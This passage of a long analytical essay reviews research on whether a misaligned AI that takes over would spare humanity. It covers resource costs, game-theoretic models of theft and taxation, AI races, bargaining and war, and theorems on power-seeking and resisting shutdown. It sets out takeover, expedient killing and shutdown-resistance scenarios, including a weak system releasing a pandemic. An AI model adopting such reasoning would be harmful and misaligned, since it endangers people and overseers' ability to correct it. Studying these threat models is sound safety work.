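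Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, so even a weight of one in a trillion corresponds to at least a billion stars.

The imaginary system in the comment under Greenblatt's post would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing everyone. At Ord's rate, even with his lowest count of stars, more than six thousand stars pass out of reach every second, so eight million are gone in about twenty minutes. If sparing people delayed the system by a month, it would kill them all. To accept that delay, it would have to value each living person at about two stars with Ord's lowest count, or about two hundred with his highest.

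This is a problem for the claim that any slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough. Christiano and Greenblatt mean a preference that is slight compared with everything in reach, which can still be strong enough for an AI to give up billions of stars. A preference strong enough for it to give up only one solar system may seem substantial by ordinary standards, but would be far too weak to justify a month's delay.

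The share of its resources that a system would give people depends on how its preferences combine, as well as on how much it cares about them. A system that gives people a billionth of its concern would not necessarily give them a billionth of its resources, which would be about 20 galaxies. Let x be the share of resources that goes to its main goal and y the share that goes to people, so that x + y = 1.

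- If the system values x + wy, with w less than 1, then every unit of resources does more good in the main goal than it does with people. People get nothing, even if w is as high as one half.
- If it values (1 − w) ln x + w ln y, each goal matters less the more it already has. The best split then gives people a share of exactly w.
- If it values x + w when people survive and just x when they don't, it pays the cost of their survival as long as w > c. They get what they need to stay alive and nothing beyond that.

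The third formula is the decision rule from the start of this section. A single mind could have any of these kinds of preferences, and you can't tell which from knowing only that it cares "a little". Slight care is useless in the first case but could be enough to keep everyone alive in the other two, though only the second would make people rich.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection without the formulas. They don't expect an AI to acquire a preference for "free people getting what they want", but suppose for the sake of argument that it has this preference among millions or billions of others, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight, and that the AI's other preferences would distort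 the small one. People who love nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to alter them.

Some of their examples apply directly to shares. An AI might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and devote the whole share to a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might decide that it can't spare much matter, put everyone's digitized brain into a simulation and leave them there, until the first people to master the simulated world make themselves its permanent dictators. The second example fits Greenblatt's estimates of the resources needed to keep people alive. If a system aims for people to survive but gives very little weight to how, it will choose the option that meets that goal with the fewest resources.

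Still, most of these examples describe bad futures for people, and in many of them people survive. They are better evidence that an AI that cared slightly about people wouldn't give them good lives than that it wouldn't keep them alive. Soares would partly dispute this distinction. In the comments on his post, he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but says that if it built an improved copy of humanity and kept that, he would still count the original people as killed.

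A reader of Yudkowsky's post distinguishes between caring a little about people and caring enough to keep them alive. For example, an AI might be willing to pay one dollar for your survival. While the Earth is intact, air and food are mostly already available. Once the AI's economy starts taking the planet apart, they become expensive manufactured goods, and a place in a space habitat costs far more than a dollar. The cost of survival does depend on what else the AI is doing, but by Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates, the total, including habitats, would be a tiny share of what such an economy produces. The example therefore works only if the amount the AI would pay is small and doesn't grow with its wealth.

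### Impatience

Ord's figure for delay assumes that the system values a galaxy equally whether it gets it now or later. If it instead discounts the future by 1 percent a year, a gain next year is worth 1 percent less to it than the same gain now. A month's delay then reduces the value of what it gains by about one part in 1,200. That loss is 50 million times as large as in Ord's figure, so a weight of one in a billion would be far too small to justify the delay.

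Greenblatt gives impatience as one of three reasons why an AI's slight care for people might fail to protect them. He worries about systems that would see a month's delay as losing much more than a millionth of the value at stake. A system that discounts future gains by about 0.0012 percent a year would already lose a millionth from a month's delay. That system would be very patient by human standards, since a gain a thousand years away would keep almost 99 percent of its value.

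Impatience also shrinks the total gain against which the system weighs the loss from leaving people alive. If it discounts the future at 1 percent a year, anything it gets in a thousand years is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of the same thing today. The nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so it is worth almost nothing to the system. The system's possible gains are therefore mostly close to home, and the Earth's matter and sunlight make up a much larger share of them.

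Greenblatt points out that impatience also works in people's favor. An impatient AI has less reason to attempt a takeover, especially if much of what it would gain will have lost its value by the time it succeeds, and more reason to accept a deal now. This makes a takeover by an impatient AI less likely, but no less dangerous if it happens. Rivalry can make a patient system behave like an impatient one, because falling a month behind a competitor may mean losing a large part of what it hoped to get.

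### Priorities too small to act on

Greenblatt's third worry, after impatience and races between AI systems, is that a system might slightly want to keep people alive, know that it does, and never get around to it. People and organizations almost never do a good job of things they care very little about and that are unrelated to their other work, even when those things are very cheap, because finding out what to do and arranging for someone to do it takes more effort than the thing seems to be worth. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible for an AI but unlikely. An AI that is already running an enormous industrial expansion might fit in one more small aim more easily than people do.

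Christiano draws a more hopeful lesson from human behavior. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many odd goals, including preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that hardly anyone still believes in. Even Yudkowsky and Soares expect that somebody who reads about the forty-one stones will bring forty-one stones home to prove a point.

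But humanity spends its $100 on an obscure cause mostly because a few people care about it a great deal. Someone who loves a rare beetle will give up weekends for it, while everyone else does nothing. This is good evidence that a large and varied population will look after almost anything, but weaker evidence about a single system in which sparing people is one of a billion faint preferences and not the main concern of any part. The comparison would fit better if there were many AI systems with different goals, and one of them cared enough about people to use its own resources to keep everyone alive.

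## When would such a system fight, steal or trade?

A system choosing the most efficient way to reach its goals has to consider how others will respond. People might punish it for stealing, or they might move away or stop working. Rival AI systems might use any delay to get ahead. These responses can change what the system does even if it gives no weight to people's interests.

### Buying, skimming and taxing

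Thompson works through the responses using his example of a paperclip maximizer that needs people's zinc. He first assumes that people are strong enough to punish theft, then removes their advantages one at a time.

In the benchmark game, people can let a theft go, or they can pay to take the zinc back and punish the system, for example by limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. With S for the system's payoff from stealing unpunished, E for trading and P for what it suffers if people punish it,

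S > E > −P

If punishing a theft would cost people less than the harm of ignoring it, they will punish it, and the system foresees this and buys instead. Otherwise they won't punish it, and the system steals. It can therefore get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing, much as societies put up with some crime. Thompson counts pollution as a kind of theft, so the same reasoning covers some by-product harm.

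Next, he supposes that the system is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can now move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The system can steal everything, or it can "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. The game repeats forever, and if the system ever steals everything, people leave for good. Its payoffs in each round are

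S > T > s > E

where T is what it gets by skimming and s is what it still gets after people have left. It never trades, because it can take zinc without paying.

Whether it skims depends on its patience. Let δ be the value it puts today on getting 1 in the next round, so that δ is close to 1 for a patient system and close to 0 for an impatient one. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing everything now is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The system therefore skims if

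δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left-hand side is the discounted value of the output the system would lose later if it stole everything today, and the right-hand side is the extra zinc it would get now.

Suppose that stealing yields 10 once, skimming yields 4 per round, and the system gets 1 per round after people have left. The condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so the system skims if δ is at least two-thirds. With δ at 0.9, skimming is worth 40 and stealing 19, so it skims. With δ at 0.5, skimming is worth 8 and stealing 11, so it steals.

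This protection works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but rivals might also collude. He therefore turns to a monopolist that people can't escape. The inequality stays the same, but s is now low because people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more. The system does better by taxing them and leaving enough to keep them working. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off it. The system might promise to limit its taxes so that people produce more.

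Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers suggest building AI systems to care only about the near future, to discourage power-seeking. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful system more predatory. But he accepts that even a patient monopolist might enslave people, and expects it to give them food, healthcare and education only as far as this increases what it can extract from them.

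In his bleakest case, the system has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AI systems are after the same zinc. It has no future income to protect. If people produce a surplus, it will steal it. So they produce just enough for themselves, which isn't worth stealing, and offer to make more if the system pays in advance. Its payoffs are now S > E > I > s, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and doing something else. Because it has to wait for the zinc, it values the trade at only βE, where β is its discount for the wait. It pays in advance if

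β ≥ I / E

If trading is worth 5 to the system and ignoring people is worth 4, the system will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Otherwise it leaves people to live at subsistence. Thompson adapts this game from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial Africa. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, which is a weakness because a system strong enough to rob them at will could presumably take back its payment too.

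Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold together:

- People cannot credibly punish the system.
- They have no way to leave its territory.
- The system is too impatient to protect its future income.

The worst that can happen to people in these games, however, is losing their zinc. The system cannot remove them and mine the zinc itself.

### When land is worth more than labour

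Thompson argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to want human workers. It might be better than people at mining zinc, but its computing power could be more useful for designing nanomachines or solving problems of interstellar engineering. It would then get more done by leaving the mining to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

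Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He gives an example with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants thirty of each and makes everything itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

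Both countries are better off trading than leaving each other alone. But if Freedonia could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land and working it with its own machines, it would do better to get rid of the Sylvanians than to trade with them.

Yudkowsky points out that cars replaced horses because the horses' work had become worth less than their feed. He also argues that Europeans could sometimes gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading peacefully and leaving them the land. Europeans bought furs from Native Americans for centuries and still took most of their land.

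Thompson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people produce more for the system than it could get from their land, energy and materials without them. Thompson writes this premise as T > s. In the numerical example, s was only 1 because few people were left to mine the zinc. If robots instead took over the mines and the surrounding farmland, raising s to 5, the condition for taxing people would become 5δ ≥ 6. No system could meet it, however patient, because δ is always below 1. If replacing people sets the system back at first but benefits it later, a patient system is more likely to do it.

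Economists' work on wages bears on this premise. Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that people might keep well-paid jobs if something limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips or restrictions on land and energy for data centers. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages there approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

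That value could be less than it takes to keep a person alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of this at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years, because land and energy are likely to be the scarce resources in the long run. People could still live well on other income, as the article notes, but after a takeover they could not count on keeping their property or pensions.

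The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size produces roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool about a dozen of today's most powerful AI chips. A system with plenty of land and few chips would gain nothing by replacing the crops with solar panels. Once it could make as many chips as it liked, it would keep a farmer on that land only if he were worth more to it than the dozen chips.

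Thompson's premise is therefore most plausible early on, while the system is short of chips and robots. A real system could tax people for as long as it needed them and then replace them, but his monopolist chooses only between taxing forever and stealing at once.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient system that harms people only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would have more reason to pay if the harm were worse. This is a standard solution among neighbours, but it is unclear what people could offer a system that already has everything it needs.

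### Races between AI systems

Rivals help people in Thompson's model because they compete for human output. If they compete instead for land, energy and a head start into space, they may be the greatest danger people face. Christiano argues this in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, more likely than a system killing people incidentally because it doesn't care about them at all.

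He reasons that going a few days faster hardly increases the resources available to AI systems as a whole, but can greatly increase one system's share of them. Imagine two AI economies of equal size that double every two days. If one loses four days by taking care to keep the Earth livable, it ends up a quarter the size of its rival. If they then divide the available resources in proportion to their size, its share falls from a half to a fifth. At Ord's rate, the two together have lost only about one part in 450 billion of the resources. But the careful system has lost three-tenths of all the resources, so caring slightly about people would not come close to justifying the delay.

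This depends on how fast the economies grow. If they doubled only once a month, a four-day delay would leave the careful system with about 48 percent instead of 50. This loss is much smaller, but still more than 20 million times the one part in a billion that Christiano and Greenblatt treat as an upper estimate when there is no race.

Both systems could avoid the loss by agreeing to slow down together. Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, therefore counts an industrial race as a threat to people only if the AI systems can't coordinate and keeping people alive would take a substantial fraction of any one system's resources. It is hard to predict whether they could coordinate. They might be able to inspect each other's code, which human governments can't do with each other's leaders, but they would also have a lot to gain by cheating.

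Soares doubts that such contests would last long. In his reply to Christiano, he says he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If so, that AI would no longer be racing against competitors, but people couldn't turn to a rival system for help.

Another commenter on Soares's post thinks there may well be several competing groups of AI systems, but that they would very likely work together to disempower people. He compares them to the colonial powers, which were constantly fighting one another. Those powers still conquered nearly everyone else, which is a good reason not to count on rivalry between AI systems to protect people.

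### Why a weaker system may kill more people

Christiano and Greenblatt both suspect that more powerful AI systems would kill fewer people through expedient harm, at least among systems strong enough to attempt a takeover. Christiano says that weak AI systems may have to threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats. They may also be unable to make sure that people aren't dangerous without killing them.

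The rule that a system spares people when w > c makes this more precise. Suppose that releasing a pandemic would raise a weak system's chance of success from 60 to 70 percent. Holding back would mean giving up a tenth of everything it hopes to gain, so it would have to care about people a great deal to do so. A system that is almost certain to win either way gives up almost nothing by sparing them.

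Greenblatt adds that a weak system may win only part of the power it wants. People then remain a threat, and killing most of them could help it keep what it has. Failed attempts could also kill many people before any system succeeds. The more rogue AI systems there are, the more likely it is that one would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic. For this reason, Greenblatt thinks that safety measures could save many lives even if they didn't ultimately prevent a takeover.

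A weak system may also have reasons not to kill. Greenblatt suggests that it might want to keep human allies for a while, and few people would go on helping a system that was killing their neighbours. It may need their labour, too. But these reasons don't protect its allies' enemies. An AI allied with one government might help it fight another, and the war could cause heavy losses that the AI didn't choose but was willing to exploit.

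Levin thinks people would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Resistance does make an outcome between the two less stable, because the survivors would have strong reasons to fight. But many wars have ended in surrender after large losses, and a system that could accept a surrender might stop killing at that point.

### Why bargaining could fail

If war is destructive, the two sides should usually be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars now understand war as a failure of bargaining. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours.

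Suppose people and AI systems dispute resources worth 1. The AI systems would win a war with probability p, and fighting would destroy a share d of the resources. From war, the AI systems can expect p(1 − d) and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

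One cause of war is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war. They would need 1.12 between them to prefer peace, but there is only 1 to divide.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. There is no earlier war between them to learn from, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win one. Weapons that work on people may do nothing to machines. Many people may also find it hard to believe that an AI could be more than a docile servant, and so see no need to bargain with it.

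The other cause is *inability to commit*. Even if both sides agree on the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal, especially if one is getting stronger. Suppose people have a 90 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance next year. Each year the two sides have resources worth 1 to divide, and whoever wins a war this year gets both years' resources, minus the fifth that fighting destroys.

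People can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 from attacking now. If they wait, they can get at most 1 this year and 0.28 next year, or 1.28 in total. They can get only 0.28 next year because the AI systems could by then expect 0.72 from war and would accept nothing less. The AI systems could promise people a larger share next year, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once they were stronger. So people attack, or the AI systems expect the attack and strike first.

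Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He thinks AI could shift power much faster, since its abilities may jump and it may help improve itself. Some deals would also shift power, because an AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off switch and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

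If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. Human armies often hold back from certain weapons or targets because they expect the other side to do the same. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. Their data centers may also be inside human cities. He proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AI systems and letting them take part in democratic politics. He also suggests giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides could agree on a border.

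Goldstein excludes systems that are dramatically stronger than people. He compares them to humans who step on anthills, since the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap widens. Still, the formulas suggest that such a system, if certain to win, would concede at most d, the share that a war would destroy. If people could destroy more than the one part in 60 billion that the system would lose from a month's delay, it would lose less by sparing them than by fighting them.

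So people might need surprisingly little power to make a deal worthwhile for the system, but they would need to keep that power. Once the system had copies and factories beyond their reach, they could do it almost no damage, and it would have no selfish reason to honor the deal.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A more hopeful argument is that misaligned AI systems would mostly cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Species and groups with conflicting interests usually deal with each other this way, and greater power doesn't obviously change that, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing.

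In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young. The wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, and they seem to keep other predators away. Humans could wipe out bees, but we benefit from having them pollinate crops. Divers swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

These are real examples of peace without shared goals, but the peace lasts because the wolves can't replace the monkeys and farmers have no cheap substitute for bees. The examples support Thompson's view of a system that still needs people, but they don't fit one that can replace them. The case of the horses shows that a long record of cooperation is poor evidence about what happens when a substitute arrives.

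Jellyfish and plankton live where people have little use for the space. They also can't build anything that threatens humanity, whereas people can build another superintelligence. Animals that lived on land people wanted to farm are a closer comparison. Wolves once lived throughout Britain and killed sheep, and people exterminated them there.

Counting species also makes peace look more common than it is, because the sea creatures people never meet include far more species than the large animals that compete with people for land. The count is weak evidence of how competition ends, and people easily overlook the species that have already disappeared.

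The argument is more convincing for AI systems that are not much stronger than people. Desperate groups can badly hurt stronger enemies, and criminal gangs often divide up territory instead of fighting to the end. This fits Goldstein's model, in which destructive wars leave more room for a deal. The model fits much less well once the weaker side can no longer hurt the stronger one.

Whether an AI would ignore people also depends on what it wants. One that wanted to reshape the Earth into a perfect sphere would probably kill everyone. Even an AI that wanted only to master the board game Go would always have a use for another computer if it wanted to work through every legal position. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ of them, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

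## Do mathematical results show that most goals lead to seeking power?

Calculating pi and mastering Go are hand-picked examples, and gathering resources doesn't help with every goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Several researchers have therefore used mathematics to find out what holds for most goals.

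### Rewards, power and "most goals"

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). The theorem is about an agent in a simplified world that is always in one of a finite number of *states*. At each step the agent takes an action, which either changes the state or leaves it the same. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always follows the course of action with the highest total reward. A discount rate, γ, sets how patient it is, like δ in Thompson's games.

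Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or go into a hallway. From the hallway it has to choose the kitchen, the garden or the workshop, and it then stays there. This world has four lasting states, meaning states in which the robot can remain forever, and shutdown is one of them. A patient robot cares almost entirely about where it ends up. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutdown is best for a quarter of goals, and the other three quarters favor the hallway. (The example in the paper is a little more complicated, because the agent can also alternate between two states.)

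Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. E means the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit for very patient agents.

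Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutting down, the robot stays in one state forever, and the reward there averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. From the hallway it can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the hallway has a power of 3/4. With n rooms the hallway's power would be n/(n + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before.

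Nobody knows whether an AI's rewards will look like random numbers, so the theorem defines "most" differently. Turner and colleagues say that a choice is better for most reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favor it as favor the alternative. Suppose the rewards are 10 for the kitchen, 5 for the garden, 2 for the workshop and 0 for shutdown. These numbers can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and the hallway is the better choice in the other 18. Whatever the starting numbers, shutdown can't be better in more arrangements than the hallway, because swapping its reward with the kitchen's turns any arrangement where shutdown is best into one where the hallway is better.

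The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting states reachable. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favor staying alive, although hardly any resemble the real scoring.

"Most" can mean much less than three quarters. If three of the robot's lasting states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, only one rearrangement in four gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. In the others, shutdown is as good as anything else it could do. So an agent that is easy to satisfy may have no reason to either resist shutdown or seek it. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A robot that looked only one step ahead would compare the hallway with shutdown, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

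They conclude that very patient optimal agents would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents".

### Three claims about power

Thorstad, whose bank-robbery example came up earlier, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Power would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
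- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

Many people pursue money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks most people wouldn't even like to. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on the claim that AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is much harder to establish than the claim that power would help it achieve its goals. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim that power would help needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and raising the probability of success is only one candidate.

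Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues to support catastrophic pursuit. One is that the theorem doesn't explain why a machine would try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown only helps explain why people couldn't easily stop a machine that was already trying. The robot avoids shutdown because it would rather be in the garden. Power in the theorem's sense is just a good position for reaching one's goals, and a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

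This is a fair reading of the theorem, but it doesn't rule out harm done for expedience. If disabling the people who can switch it off is the easiest way to stay on, a machine could do great damage without any wider ambition. Whether it is the easiest way depends on facts about people, switches and weapons that the theorem doesn't cover.

Thorstad also argues that the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace shutdown with ten states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the robot only counts sheep. It can move freely among these states but can never leave them. Ten of the thirteen lasting states in the robot's world are now in Dreamland. If each lasting state is equally likely to be best, entering Dreamland is best for ten thirteenths of goals, or about 77 percent. With a thousand Dreamland states, the figure would be 99.7 percent.

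The share of goals that favor staying out of Dreamland depends on how finely someone divides up the world. If the ten ways of counting sheep are treated as separate options, the count implies that Dreamland would make most AI systems harmless. Someone could object that an intelligent agent would see the ten as much the same. If they always have the same reward as one another, they amount to a single option, and three quarters of goals again favor staying out. So the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't tell us much by itself.

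I would be too quick to say that this leaves nothing of the theorem.

A defender can reasonably answer that the differences between the kitchen, the garden and the workshop matter for many goals, while the differences between the ten sheep-counting states do not. But this answer replaces a neutral count with a judgment about which differences are likely to matter. Dreamland is also harmless partly by assumption. In the real world, a machine with the goal of counting sheep forever would need electricity, and it might resist anyone who could unplug it.

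Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't predict how an agent will behave from how it would behave if its goals were rearranged. A robot that gives shutdown a reward of 10 will shut down, whatever it would have done with other numbers. Counting rearrangements matters only if the robot could easily have ended up with another one. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. His upbringing made the ranking that puts helping first far more likely than the others, so he is no less likely to help if blackmail and murder are also possible. Counting rearrangements would wrongly cut his chance of helping from a half to a quarter, because there would be four options instead of two.

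A small formula shows how much this matters. If training makes shutdown k times as likely to be the best state as each of the three rooms, the share of goals that favor avoiding it is

3 / (3 + k)

This is three quarters when k = 1, a tenth when k = 27, and a hundredth when k = 297. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

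In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the mathematics. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave perfectly in training. When the agent meets a new situation, this assumption doesn't limit the rewards of states it has never visited. So for each reward function that favors shutdown, there is an equally likely one that favors another state the agent can keep returning to. Each additional state of this kind adds another such reward function, so the chance of shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

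Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal chances. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Today's models also learn general features, such as theft, and apply them to new cases. This is a good reason to reject the assumption, but it doesn't show how widely models apply what they learn. Thorstad himself thinks it might be wise to include more shutdown requests in training.

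### Random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, what Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. A desire gives each possible world a number for how much Sia would like it. Gallow makes three assumptions about these numbers:

- No world has a higher expected number than any other.
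- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another.

It follows that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is wiping out humanity and the other is dancing. If she has n acts to choose from, and worlds are detailed enough to include what she does, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. That is at least 25 percent with three acts and 12.5 percent with four.

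This is consistent with the three quarters in the robot example. The robot has four complete plans, which end in the kitchen, the garden, the workshop or shutdown. Any two of them are equally likely to be the better one, and each has a one in four chance of being the best. Three of the four begin with going into the hallway, so the best plan has a three in four chance of beginning that way. Gallow finds the same bias in sequences of decisions. If Sia can take one of ten prizes, offered one per day, nine of her ten plans begin with letting the first prize go.

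He finds two other biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, and averages tend to be near the middle. If an act leads for certain to one world, its value varies twice as widely as that of an act with equal chances of leading to four worlds, so it is more often the best option and more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 percent instead of a third each.

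Sia is also more likely than not to keep her present desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will take the first prize. Two of the three possible results follow from keeping her desires, so if each result is equally likely to be best, the probability that she keeps them is two-thirds. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to one's goals. This objection may not apply to Gallow's calculation, because Sia ranks whole futures by the desires she has now.

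These biases are different from a drive to survive, and can favor risking death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. An option that a bias favors can also still be very unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

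It is also unclear whether the biases would make Sia more or less likely to get rid of people. Without people, she might face fewer threats to her future choices, but she might also have fewer choices to make, because other agents force decisions on her. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they reacted, which could leave a lot to chance. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

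There is reason to doubt the assumption that Sia's liking for one world tells us nothing about her liking for another. A paperclip maximizer that likes a world with a million paperclips will like a world with a million and one slightly more. Its goal ranks a huge number of worlds by a single feature, whereas a typical random desire follows no pattern. Gallow's even odds are therefore a good answer to anyone who argues that random desires would lead to catastrophe, but they are weak evidence about an AI with a simple, open-ended goal.

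### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney also starts from random goals, but he defends part of the convergence thesis. His agents maximize expected utility when choosing among *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. One position gives an agent more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. A goal is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, *strictly* convergent if more likely than not, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

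Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a 50 percent chance, leaving 25 percent for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any one of them a 90 percent chance, leaving 5 percent for each of the others. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 50 percent chance of getting it from the weak position and a 90 percent chance from the strong one. For an agent that is happy with either of two outcomes, the chance rises from 75 to 95 percent. Every agent with any preference among the outcomes does better in the strong position, so power of this sort is absolutely convergent.

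Agents will also take risks to move from the weak position to the strong one. The agent with a single favorite would accept up to a 44 percent chance of being stuck with its worst outcome, while the agent that is happy with two outcomes would accept only about 21 percent.

If one position offers all the options of another and more, power is strictly but not absolutely convergent, because some agents have no use for the extra options. Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates the older claims about survival and information. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which is the only option it would have had if it had died, and an agent with free information can always ignore it.

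Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and for such choices Tarsney proves a negative result. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first of two positions lets an agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent and leaves the other nine at about 8 percent each. An agent that likes all but one outcome prefers the first position, which is sure to satisfy it, because the second would do so only 92 percent of the time. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent.

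So we can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing more about how likely each type of agent is. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every position and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

This matters less as absolute power comes within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get the one it most wanted, whatever its goals, so no position could be better for it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a better guide to an AI with a good chance of such power than to one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from it and seeking power can rule out a quiet private life. Even an AI close to absolute power might not seek it if its prospects were already very good or if trying would require too great a sacrifice. It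 might also dislike seeking power in itself, though Tarsney points out that a random agent is no more likely to dislike it than to like it.

### Human override as a cost

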